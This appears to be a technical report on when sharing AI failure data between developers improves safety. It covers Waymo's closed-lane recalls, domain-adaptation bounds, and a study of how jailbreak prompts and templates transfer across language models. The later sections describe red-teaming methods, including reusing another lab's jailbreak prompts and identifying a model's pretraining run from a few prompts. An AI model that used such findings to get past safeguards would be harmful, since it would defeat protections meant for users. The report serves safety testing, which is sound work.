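# Sharing failure and incident data between AI developers: when it improves safety

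## What failure data is and the ways another developer can use it

Failure data is any record of an AI system doing harm, nearly doing harm, or failing a safety test. Companies that build language models keep transcripts of attacks on them. Companies that build self-driving cars keep crash reports and logs of the moments when a human took the wheel, and robotics laboratories keep recordings of runs in which the robot dropped a cup. A developer collects these records mainly to repair its own system. When records are shared, the developer whose system failed is the contributor, and the developer that uses its records is the recipient. A pool is a standing arrangement through which several developers contribute and use records. Transfer is a measured change in the safety of the recipient's system caused by the contributor's data. The recipient hopes for an improvement, but transfer can also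 be negative, leaving its system less safe than its own data alone would have left it.

### One failure, two developers

In spring 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, describes the incidents. In six events on April 11 and 19, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in the second half of June, and then resumed freeway driving.

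The closed-lane incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesman pointed out in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the latest incidents came after corrective actions for the ones in May. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix and keeping its cars off freeways.

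Suppose a second company is preparing driverless cars for the same roads. Its cars use different sensors and software, and nobody has seen them enter a closed lane, though they may have. How much this company can learn from Waymo's failures depends on what Waymo shares, what the company does with it, and how different the two cars are.

### Incidents, near misses and test failures

Waymo's filings describe near misses in which cars drove at speed where construction crews might be working. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for any event that caused real-world harm (a harm event) or could have caused it but did not (a near miss). It distinguishes incidents from "issues", which are flaws in the system that lead to an incident only under certain outside conditions. The closest equivalent in a developer's files is a test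 failure, such as when a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system on purpose to find its flaws) gets a model to explain how to make a poison and nobody is poisoned.

The three kinds of failure data differ in how much they prove and how common they are. A harm event proves that the failure can happen outside a laboratory, but harm events are rare. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Test failures are plentiful because a developer can produce more by running more tests, but they don't show how often the same conditions would arise with real users or on real roads.

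### What the records contain

A US federal crash report is a form with a written narrative and fields for the vehicle's make, model and mileage, its driving software version, who was responsible for the driving, and whether automation was engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to the published files, warns that entries may be incomplete or unverified and that one crash may have several reports. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* explains that companies can claim confidentiality for the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for. Another developer would probably want those three fields most. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adds that even the most comprehensive public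 crash datasets lack the exact time and detailed movement data, which the company's own logs would hold.

A disengagement is a moment when a self-driving system hands over control, or a human takes over, during testing. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies had to summarise disengagements every year, giving the road type, who initiated the handover, and a plain-language description of the circumstances, such as weather or construction. The rule's definition covers detected failures and takeovers that safety required. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports also included precautionary and routine interventions, and that California dropped the requirement in 2026 because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Test drivers' takeovers now count only when they respond to a malfunction that stops the system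 from driving reliably. The older reports therefore probably contain many entries in which nothing failed.

A red-team transcript records a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, including the model's replies. A person or another model has usually labeled whether the attempt succeeded. Unlike a crash form, the transcript contains the whole event, because the event is the conversation. It may still omit the hidden instructions that the developer gave the model, or fail to identify the model's version.

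Recordings of failed robot runs capture, many times a second, what the robot sensed (camera images, joint angles, sometimes forces) and the commands it issued. Those commands come from its policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. The last kind of record, the incident investigation, is mostly prose, with a chronology, an explanation and a list of remedies. Waymo's recall report is a short example.

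### Raw record, scenario, cause

A developer can share the same failure at three levels. The first is the raw record, which is the log itself. For the cones of May 18, it would be the camera, radar and lidar streams (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), the objects the software reported, and the path it selected. This record is complete, but it is in the contributor's format and from the contributor's viewpoint, which depends on details such as the height of the roof sensor.

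A scenario reconstructs the situation in which a system failed, but leaves out the system itself. Test engineers distinguish three levels of precision, which go back to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario describes the situation in words: a car on a freeway approaches a lane closed by cones, and another hazard appears in the open lane. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as the spacing of the cones, the speed of the car, the distance to the hazard and the amount of light. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter. Four parameters with five values each give 5⁴ = 625 concrete scenarios, so one failure can yield hundreds of situations, most of which nobody has driven through. Sandhaus and colleagues also see a commercial advantage, because companies could put crash-prone road scenarios on a shared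 virtual platform without exposing the models that handle them.

The cause is why the failure happened. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the software gave too much weight to avoiding another danger on the freeway "and/or" did not detect that it was entering a work zone. Which explanation applies matters to the second company, because failing to detect the closure calls for better perception, while entering a detected closure to avoid another danger calls for different priorities. The form's separate box for describing the cause is empty in this filing.

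Each step from log to explanation removes detail specific to the contributor's car, which makes the material easier to apply elsewhere, but it also adds the contributor's judgement. The autumn entries may mean that Waymo misread the spring ones, or the repair may have been sound and the new situations different. A recipient with only the July filing could not have told which, but one with the logs could at least have investigated.

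### Six uses, from the most direct to the least

Some failures have a cause that both developers share, such as a supplier, a training method or a road layout. If both companies buy their list of planned road closures from one vendor, and the list leaves out ramps, the second company can correct it the same afternoon it learns of the omission, without any machine learning. A company could also copy another's procedures, even if its software is completely different. Besides new software, Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one.

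The second use is to search the recipient's own logs for events like the contributor's failure. In this example, the recipient would look for every time a car passed a closure sign or crossed a line of cones. Perhaps the safety driver took over each time and nobody noticed a pattern.

Building a test takes more work. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. The recipient may have to write the criteria itself, since the contributor's car might be right to stop where the recipient's should change lanes. For language models, a test can be as simple as sending the same attack to a different model and judging the reply.

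The next two uses involve training. A machine-learning model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific collection. To find out whether a model has learned something general, developers run a held-out test, which scores the model on examples kept out of training. This test is easy to get wrong with failure data. If the seven cars of May 18 all met the same cones, their recordings are closer to one example than to seven, and a developer who trains on four and tests on three is mostly testing whether the model can reproduce what it was trained on.

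A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens another model's inputs or outputs for harm. Its developer trains it on transcripts labeled harmful or harmless, and because the classifier is separate from the model it protects, those transcripts can come from another developer's model. To train its own model on failures, the recipient also needs a correct response for each one, such as a refusal or, in a driving failure, the path a careful driver would have taken. Failure records do not normally include these responses.

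The last use is estimating a failure rate, which doesn't fix anything by itself. The rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Waymo's eleven autumn events would mean a rate of 1.1% if its cars had met 1,000 closures in that time, and 0.011% if they had met 100,000. News accounts of the recall give only the number of events, not how many closures the cars met. NHTSA similarly warns that the summary counts in its crash files are not normalised, so a company with more crashes may simply have driven more.

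The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, already names several of these uses in its rules. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what recipients may do with shared information, including running evaluations, improving safeguards, creating synthetic data for fine-tuning, and looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems.

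"Improves safety" means something different for each use:

| Use | What the recipient needs | What would count as safer |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a shared supplier or procedure | The cause, and evidence that both developers share it | The fault is gone from the recipient's system |
| Search its own logs | A sentence or two about the situation | The search finds failures nobody had noticed, and the developer repairs them |
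| Build a test | A scenario and pass/fail criteria | The system fails, the developer repairs it, and it then passes new variants |
| Train a safeguard classifier | Many raw records with labels | The classifier catches more harm at the same rate of false alarms |
| Train the model itself | Many raw records with correct responses, in a form the model can take in | The model fails less on held-out tests from the recipient's own use, without new faults such as refusing harmless requests or braking for nothing |
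| Estimate a failure rate | Counts of failures and of opportunities | The estimate predicts the recipient's failures better than its own data could, and leads to a better decision about release |

A developer can get one of these gains without the others. Two sentences about cones might lead the second company to a serious fault in its own cars, even if the recordings behind those sentences are worthless to it as training data. A classifier can learn to block the phrasing that one laboratory's red-teamers favour while the model behind it stays as easy to fool as before. When a system fails a borrowed test, the developer learns that a fault exists, but it needs another experiment to find out whether training on that test removes the fault or only that one instance of it.

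### Three differences that can block transfer

A model's architecture is the arrangement of computations that turns its inputs into outputs, and training shapes those computations. Two systems that differ in either may fail in different places, or in the same place for different reasons. If driving software has a separate planning module, an engineer can find the ranking of hazards and change it. A single network that goes straight from camera images to steering has no such ranking to edit, though it could make the same mistake. An attack on one language model may also work on another because both learned from much the same text, or it may fail because their developers taught refusal differently.

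Modality is the kind of signal a system takes in or gives out, such as text, images, speech or lidar. A company whose cars have only cameras cannot feed Waymo's lidar recordings directly to its model. An attack that depends on odd spelling may have no spoken equivalent. Differences in modality most limit the use of raw records, since a written description of a closed ramp does not depend on which sensor recorded it.

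Embodiment is the physical form of a robot or vehicle, including its sensors, joints and controls. Even a perfect reconstruction of the scene can mislead, because the right action depends on the body. Suppose a car and a loaded truck both approach the cones at 30 metres per second. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs 75 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the truck needs 150 if it brakes at 3. If the truck learned when to start braking from the car's corrected recordings, it would still be moving at about 76 kilometres an hour where the car had stopped.

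That is one form of domain shift, a difference between the contributor's data and the recipient's use, either in the situations that arise or in the right responses to them. Theorists have derived limits, called domain-adaptation bounds, on how much error such a shift can add. A shift can also occur within one company. In April, Waymo's cars drove past signs at a ramp in Phoenix, and in May they drove between cones from the next lane in California.

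## Estimating in advance how much borrowed data is worth

A developer usually has to decide whether to pay for another company's failure data before seeing much of it. Domain-adaptation theory is the branch of machine learning that studies models trained on one set of cases and used on another. Its papers call the contributor's data the source and the recipient's data the target. The theory can help show which quantities determine the data's value and which of those the recipient can measure before committing, but it rarely yields a usable number for a real system.

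### Different situations or different right responses

Theorists call the domain shift between two developers covariate shift when only the situations differ, and concept shift when the same situation calls for different responses.

Suppose a laboratory's red-team transcripts are nearly all in English and the recipient's users mostly write in Thai. A model should refuse to help make a poison in either language, so this is covariate shift. If a contributor recorded lane closures in daylight and the recipient's cars will encounter them mostly at night, that is also covariate shift, because a car should stay out of a closed lane at any hour.

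Copyright gives an example of concept shift. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked four language models for their policy on copyright infringement. One stated policy was absolute, two had conditions, and one depended on how the user framed the request. A transcript that one laboratory files as a failure may therefore be acceptable behaviour at another. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problem across public datasets, and its safeguard classifier has a "Controversial" label for inputs on which reasonable policies differ. For driving, *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) lists national rules for turning at a red light. A US driver may generally turn right after a full stop if the way is clear, while a British driver turning left must wait for green.

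The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight the borrowed cases so that their mix matches the recipient's. If the contributor's cars fail at 5% of daytime closures and 30% of night-time ones, and 80% of its closures are in daytime, its overall failure rate is 10%. A recipient that meets half its closures at night should expect 17.5% if its cars are otherwise alike, and reweighting produces that figure. But reweighting can't make up for conditions missing from the borrowed data. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) reports simulations in which borrowed data gave no help at a point outside the range that the source covered.

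Reweighting does not correct for concept shift, because the contributor's labels are wrong for the recipient, which must relabel the cases under its own rules. Reweighting also cannot correct a failure-rate estimate for differences between the two systems. The same traffic cones may stop one car but not the other, however the cases are weighted.

Which form of shift a recipient faces depends partly on what its system takes as input. A change in which side of the road traffic uses can act as concept shift. In a simulation in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a driving policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on. But *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a driving policy trained only on US maps scored 0.747 for realism on Singapore's roads, against 0.748 for one whose training included Singapore. Its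 developers conclude that it had learned to follow the layout of the lanes instead of one side of the road. For such a system, the right response (following the lane's direction) is the same in both countries, and only the roads differ. A safeguard classifier could benefit similarly from reading the safety policy along with the content. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) takes this approach, training and testing under five safety policies, whereas earlier guard models had one fixed policy built in.

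### The Ben-David bound

The best-known result in the field limits how badly a model can do when it moves from one set of cases to the other. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider yes-or-no judgements, such as harmful or harmless, and a class of models, meaning all the models that a given training method could produce. They proved that for every model in the class:

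recipient's error ≤ contributor's error + ½ × divergence + λ

The contributor's error is how often the model gets the contributor's cases wrong, which a held-out test measures.

The divergence compares the contributor's cases with the recipient's without using labels. It is based on how often two models from the class disagree with each other on each set of cases. If they disagree on 5% of one set and 25% of the other, the gap is 20 percentage points. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair of models in the class can produce. It therefore depends on the models as well as the data, and making the class more flexible can increase it but not reduce it.

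The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest total error a single model can achieve on both sets, adding its error on the contributor's cases to its error on the recipient's. If two laboratories want opposite answers to the same request, any one model must be wrong for one of them, so heavy concept shift makes λ large.

The proof takes three steps. Let h\* be the best joint model and h the model under test. First, on the recipient's cases, h can be wrong only where h\* is also wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the error rate of h\* plus their rate of disagreement. Second, by the definition of divergence, that rate of disagreement is at most their rate of disagreement on the contributor's cases plus half the divergence. Third, on the contributor's cases, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their error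 rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the error rates of h\* on the two sets of cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier errs on 4% of the contributor's transcripts, the largest gap in disagreement is 10 points, and the best joint model errs on 1% of one set and 2% of the other. The classifier's error on the recipient's transcripts is then at most 4 + 10 + (1 + 2) = 17%. The full theorem adds a margin because the divergence is estimated from a limited sample.

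### How heavily to count borrowed cases

A recipient with some labeled cases of its own can train on both sets. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises

α × (error on own cases) + (1 − α) × (error on borrowed cases)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the recipient's own cases count. A high α makes the result noisy, because those cases are few. A low α lets in more of the mismatch.

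If there is no mismatch, every case should count equally, whether borrowed or not. Otherwise the best α depends on the size of each set, on the total mismatch A (roughly, half the divergence plus λ), and on d, a standard measure of the model class's flexibility. Once the recipient has more than d/A² cases of its own, the α that minimises the bound is 1, which means ignoring the borrowed data, even if the supply is infinite. In the paper's illustration, d is 1,601 and A is 0.715, so the threshold is about 3,130 cases. Even below the threshold, a borrowed set can be too small to make up for the mismatch it introduces.

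They tested this on Amazon reviews, training classifiers to tell praise from complaint in clothing reviews, partly on reviews of other products. The α that minimised an approximate version of the bound gave low error in every comparison. Reviews of more distant products led to more mistakes, and with enough clothing reviews the borrowed ones stopped being useful. The bound's curve had a similar shape to that of the actual error, but its values were useless as forecasts. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, an error rate worse than guessing. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (2020) found a similar limit in simulations. When the two tasks were far apart, extra source samples stopped helping beyond a certain point, while extra target samples kept reducing the error.

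### What the bound cannot tell a recipient

The bound is an upper limit on error, so transfer may still work when the bound is high. A low bound would be reassuring, but a recipient can rarely establish one, because λ includes an error on the recipient's own cases that can't be measured without labels for them. Ben-David and colleagues concede that a developer with enough labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to borrow data. In their experiment on reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, because "terrible" is a complaint about any product, but it is much less reasonable for two laboratories' rules on copyright.

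*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without labels from the recipient's use, assuming pure covariate shift can't guarantee success unless the two sets of situations are also similar and some single model does well on both. The paper also constructs pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

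The bounds are even less useful for neural networks. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 published bounds. Twenty-two contain a term that can't be estimated without the recipient's labels, and none of the original papers calculated its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson calculated four bounds on two easy tasks, recognising digits and classifying X-rays. All four came out above 1, so they guaranteed nothing, since the error can't exceed 100% anyway. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. A developer of a large model is unlikely to get a useful guarantee this way.

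A less ambitious measurement is within reach. Ben-David and colleagues' paper also contains a cruder bound, in which the place of λ goes to the share of cases where the two developers' right responses differ. A recipient can estimate that share on the contributor's cases, which are plentiful. Its staff could label a few hundred borrowed transcripts under their own policy, without seeing the contributor's labels. If they disagree with the contributor on 12%, that is roughly the size of the concept shift, at least for the situations the contributor has met. (The cruder bound pays for this with a divergence term that no finite sample can estimate accurately, so it doesn't yield a guarantee either.)

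### Measuring the distance between two sets of records

Ben-David and colleagues offer a practical substitute for the divergence that is easy to build. A developer mixes equal numbers of its own and the contributor's records, hides the labels, and trains a classifier to tell which company each record came from. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimated divergence is 2 × (1 − 2e). This is 0 when the classifier is wrong half the time, meaning the two sets look alike, and 2 when it separates them perfectly. The true divergence may be higher, because a better classifier might find more differences.

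The score can also be high for reasons unrelated to whether the failures transfer. For example, a classifier can separate the records perfectly by recognising one company's timestamp format.

Two studies tested scores like this and reached different conclusions about how useful the scores are. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Adding one hospital's data to another's raised AUC by 0.08 in one pairing and lowered it by 0.01 in another. The separating classifier's score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in performance when a model trained at one hospital was tested at another. This correlation is weak, but comparisons of age, sex, race and death rates showed no significant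 correlation. The score was still good enough for choosing which hospitals' data to add in the cases they tried. For one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals by this score raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

Rao and Chimalakonda (2026), in *Cross-Project Bug Localization*, study data closer to this report's subject: records of software failures. They tested three models that rank a project's files by how likely each is to contain the fault described in a bug report. Across 63 pairings of 13 open-source projects, they compared training on about a fifth of the recipient project's bugs with training on that fifth plus another project's bugs. Borrowing helped on average, but it made results worse in 9.5% of pairings for one model and in 30.2% for each of the other two. How well a classifier could tell the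 two projects' data apart did not predict the gain for any of the three models.

The same pairing could also help one model and harm another. For any two of the three models, the effect went in the same direction in only 44% to 54% of pairings. The hospital results were more consistent across model types, perhaps because those models all used the same table of measurements, while the bug models represent code in quite different ways. The situation for developers of language models and driving systems is probably closer to the bug study, so one company's reported gain is weak evidence for another company whose model works differently.

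When a pool has many contributors, the recipient must also decide whose data to use. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, studied a favourable case in which the same classifier is best for every contributor. Even then, if the labels are noisy, no method that uses only the data can guarantee that error will keep falling as more contributors join with a fixed number of cases each. A method that also uses a ranking of contributors by closeness to the recipient can achieve most of the possible gain. Engineers may be able to make a rough ranking from what they know about each company's sensors, users and roads, even if nobody can measure exactly how close each contributor is.

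Each recipient needs its own ranking of data sources, because company A's data can be more useful to company B than B's data is to A. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) moved a simulated pedestrian to a place where traffic was slower and drivers yielded more, and the pedestrian had few collisions without retraining. A simulated pedestrian that had learned to rely on yielding drivers would presumably do worse if moved to a place with faster traffic and drivers who yielded less.

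### A worked example: 50 cases and an offer of 5,000

Suppose a recipient has tested its system on 50 cases to estimate its failure rate, and a contributor offers 5,000 more. The rate is near 10%, so a single case, scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, has a variance of about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The average of n cases has a variance of 0.09/n. If the cases come from the recipient's own use, this variance is also the expected squared error of the estimate.

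The contributor's average has a second source of error. Let b be the difference between the contributor's true failure rate and the recipient's. The expected squared error is then 0.09/5000 + b², and the number of own cases that would do equally well is

0.09 / (0.09/5000 + b²)

The contributor's 5,000 cases are worth about 215 of the recipient's own if the contributor's rate differs from the recipient's by two percentage points (b = 0.02), and about 9 if it differs by ten points (b = 0.1).

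These values assume that the recipient gives the borrowed average the ideal weight. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula. When the two datasets are independent, the ideal weight is the variance of the recipient's own average divided by the sum of that variance, the variance of the borrowed average and b². Here the weight is 81% for b = 0.02 and 15% for b = 0.1. The recipient could instead pool all 5,050 cases and take the average.

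| Mismatch b | Worth of the 5,000 borrowed cases | Most that any number of borrowed cases could be worth | Own and borrowed, ideally weighted | Own and borrowed in one pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | no limit | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 0.02 | 215 | 225 | 265 | 220 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 36 | 86 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 59 | 9 |

*All values are in equivalent own cases, rounded. The recipient starts with 50.*

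The value cannot exceed 0.09/b², however many records are shared. At b = 0.02, ten times as many records would raise it only from 215 to 224, while halving the mismatch to 0.01 would raise it to about 760. A recipient with money to spend should therefore buy records that match more closely, or pay to relabel and reweight the ones it has, before buying more of the same kind.

The bottom row is a case of negative transfer. In the single pile, 99% of the cases are the contributor's, so the estimate is almost as far off as the contributor's rate. The recipient began with 50 cases and ends with the equivalent of 9. A larger offer makes this more likely because the mismatch does more harm as the borrowed share grows. *CTRL Your Shift* (2025) derives this trade-off for pools of many small datasets. Robotics researchers have also seen negative transfer in policies trained on another robot's runs.

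With the ideal weight, borrowing never does harm in this example, and even a bad source should get a little weight. Ben-David and colleagues' rule can instead set the weight to exactly zero, because their bound adds the mismatch directly. Squared error squares the mismatch, which makes a small contribution negligible.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) estimated such exchange rates for intensive care in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. Using records of 400,000 patients from nine databases, they asked how many local patients a hospital would need to match a model trained elsewhere. They distinguish three stages: a hospital with very few patients of its own should use the outside model unchanged, one with more should refit that model to its own patients, and one with plenty should train on its own data alone.

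If the same model is best for both developers and only their situations differ, more borrowed data can keep helping without a fixed limit, though each borrowed case may count for less than one of the borrower's own. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's account, n borrowed cases count as about n^(1/ρ) of the borrower's own cases, where ρ (rho) measures how hard the transfer is. Ignoring constants, 5,000 borrowed cases count in full if ρ = 1, but as only about 71 if ρ = 2. Londschien and colleagues cite an earlier finding that quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data, which is what ρ = 2 would give.

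### Those who gain most can check least

The table is useful only to a recipient that knows b. With 50 cases, the standard error of the recipient's own failure rate (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √(0.09/50), or about 0.04. If it saw five failures, its true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 18%. If a contributor's rate is 12%, the true mismatch could then be zero or eight points, because recipient rates of 12% and 4% both fall within that range. To distinguish a two-point mismatch from none by the usual standard of two standard errors, the recipient would need about 1,100 cases of its own, and borrowed data equivalent to 215 more would then add little.

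Oberst and colleagues show that this is a general problem. The obvious estimate of the mismatch, b, is the difference between the two observed rates. That difference contains the noise of both rates, so b is at least as hard to measure as the failure rate. In the example, the single pile makes the estimate worse once b exceeds 0.043, which is one standard error of the difference. A conventional test requires about two standard errors, so mismatches between roughly 0.043 and 0.085 make the estimate worse and will more often than not go undetected.

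Some statistical methods give borrowed data less weight as its observed difference from the recipient's data grows. This limits the error that borrowing can add, but no such method can beat using the recipient's own data alone at every value of b. In Oberst and colleagues' simulations, most methods did worst when the mismatch was three to five times the standard error of the recipient's own estimate, which is large enough to cause harmful error but small enough to be hard to detect. *Beyond Exchangeability* (2026) tested a selective method for borrowing outside patients in clinical trials. The method kept 97.5% of them when there was no mismatch. When the mismatch was large, it kept only 0.1%, so its estimate stayed unbiased but gained nothing from the outside data.

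Borrowing can still be worthwhile for a developer with little data. In Rao and Chimalakonda's study, the number of bug reports a project already had was the best predictor of its gain for two of the three models, and projects with fewer reports tended to gain more (correlations of −0.65 and −0.56). But such a developer can't use its own failure counts to judge whether the borrowed data fits. It needs other evidence, such as a supplier it shares with the contributor or its own staff's judgement of the contributor's cases.

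### A checklist for predicting transfer

1. Have staff label a sample of the contributor's cases under the recipient's own rules. If they often disagree with the contributor's labels, relabel the data or use only the situations.
2. List the situations the recipient expects to meet, and mark those the contributor has never recorded. The borrowed data is unlikely to help there.
3. Train a classifier to separate the two sets of records, and find out which features it relies on. Use the score to rank contributors, never as proof that one is close enough.
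4. Write down the largest plausible difference in failure rates, b, and the reasons for believing it is no larger. With a failure rate of p, the borrowed data is worth at most p(1 − p)/b² own cases. If the recipient already has several times that many, it has little to gain.
5. Choose a weight for the borrowed data using that b. Don't let the contributor's larger number of records set it.
6. Keep some of the recipient's own cases out of training, and compare the system it will actually release with and without the borrowed data.

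## Testing a language model with another lab's red-team transcripts

A developer can run the attacker's prompts from another lab's red-team transcripts on its own model without training on them. If the model gives harmful help, the developer has found a fault, even if the prompt was written for another model. A refusal is harder to interpret because the other lab kept these prompts for having worked against a different model. The less the two models' weaknesses overlap, the less the developer can conclude from a refusal.

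### How closely two models' weaknesses match

Most of these prompts are jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the jailbreaks that worked on 150 small models whose training differed in known ways.

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict text from a very large collection, and then post-training, where it learns to answer requests and refuse some of them. Chang and colleagues started with models that Ai2, a US research institute, had pretrained on 25 different collections of text, called data recipes. Each recipe had three pretraining runs that differed only in their seed, which sets the model's random starting values and the order in which it reads the text. The researchers then made two versions of each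 of these 75 models, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order. All 150 resulting models have one billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million replies across all models, and a separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The researchers calculated how often each prompt got past each model's refusals, then correlated these rates for each pair of models, correcting for the noise of having only 20 replies per prompt. The correlation would be 1 for two identical models and 0 for two with unrelated weaknesses.

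| What the two models share | Correlation | Force that one model's most damaging tenth of prompts keeps on the other | Prompts that reliably break one model and also reliably break the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| The data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

*"Reliably" means at least nine times in ten. All the models had the same safety training.*

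Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one model's rates that the other's rates account for. That share is about 97% for two models from the same run, 66% when the seed differs, and 61% when the recipe differs too. So most of the mismatch comes from chance differences between runs, and surprisingly little comes from the choice of text.

Training runs can produce different models even when they use the same seed. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the original seed, code and data, and the three resulting models correlated at only 0.844 on average. Graphics processors can add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the tiny differences that result grow during training. A lab that retrains its own model from scratch may therefore need to red-team it again.

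Companies that build on the same published model are in a much better position, because they share a pretraining run, which is a shared cause in the sense used earlier. Each should learn a lot from the other's transcripts, though they probably wouldn't match as closely as 0.984, since two companies would not use identical safety training. If a contributor won't name its base model, the recipient may be able to work it out. Chang and colleagues used 50 randomly chosen prompts to match a model to its pretraining run, out of 75 candidates, and were right 98% of the time. The same method could identify a contributor that wanted to stay anonymous.

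### Strong prompts carry over, but the best one changes

For each model, Chang and colleagues took the 322 prompts (a tenth of the set) that broke it most often and measured how often they broke a second model. They chose the prompts using half of the first model's replies and scored that model on the other half, so that chance wouldn't inflate the result. On a model with a different data recipe, the prompts worked 91.9% as often as on the first model. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, the figure would have been only a little above 53%, because the judge counted 52.8% of all replies as non-refusals.

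The best attack was much less consistent across models. Of the prompts, 1,212 combine 91 templates (wrappers reusable across requests) with 300 harmful requests. When two models came from the same pretraining run, the same template worked best on both in 67% of pairs. When their pretraining seeds differed, this fell to 27%.

The two results are compatible because one is an average over hundreds of prompts and the other depends on which template succeeds most often. For example, three templates might succeed 96%, 95% and 94% of the time on one model, and 90%, 94% and 92% on another. Their average would fall only from 95% to 92%, but the best template on the first model would be the worst on the second.

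Near-ties between templates explain only some of the reversals. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run of the same recipe, compared with 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run.

Chang and colleagues also estimated how strong each template was in general and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both to leave the effect of each pairing of template and request. These pairing effects correlated at only about 0.37 between models with different recipes. Much of the similarity between two models therefore comes from some templates being strong and some requests being easy to refuse, while the effects of specific pairings vary by model. A contributor that shares only its top ten attacks is sharing the findings whose ranking is least likely to hold on another model, so a recipient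 does better with a broad sample of strong prompts.

### What to expect from a different developer

The study compares its 150 models with only one model from outside the experiment, Ai2's own OLMo 2 1B, in the version from before its final reinforcement-learning stages. OLMo's correlation with the 150 models averaged 0.636 and ranged from 0.443 to 0.704. Based on the square of the average correlation, a typical model's results account for about 40% of the variation in OLMo's.

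Models from two independent developers would probably match less well than that. Ai2 pretrained both OLMo 2 1B and the models in the experiment, and Chang and colleagues copied their safety training from OLMo 2 1B almost unchanged. One of the 25 recipes makes up most of OLMo 2 1B's training text, yet the models trained on that recipe correlated with OLMo at only 0.671. Models from companies that write their own refusal policies and collect their own training examples differ in more ways than these do.

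Chang and colleagues found the same gap between same-run and different-run pairs at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, but they tested no larger models. The gap also persisted when they switched to a different set of safety data, although both models in each pair still shared the same set. These results don't establish what the correlation would be between two companies' leading models.

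The automated judge is another weakness. When two of the researchers labeled a sample of replies by hand, they found it had often counted refusals as compliance. Correcting for this reduces the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The main finding is less affected than the rates. On four models with hand-labeled replies, pairs from the same run still matched more closely than pairs from different runs.

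### Similar internal representations predict shared weaknesses

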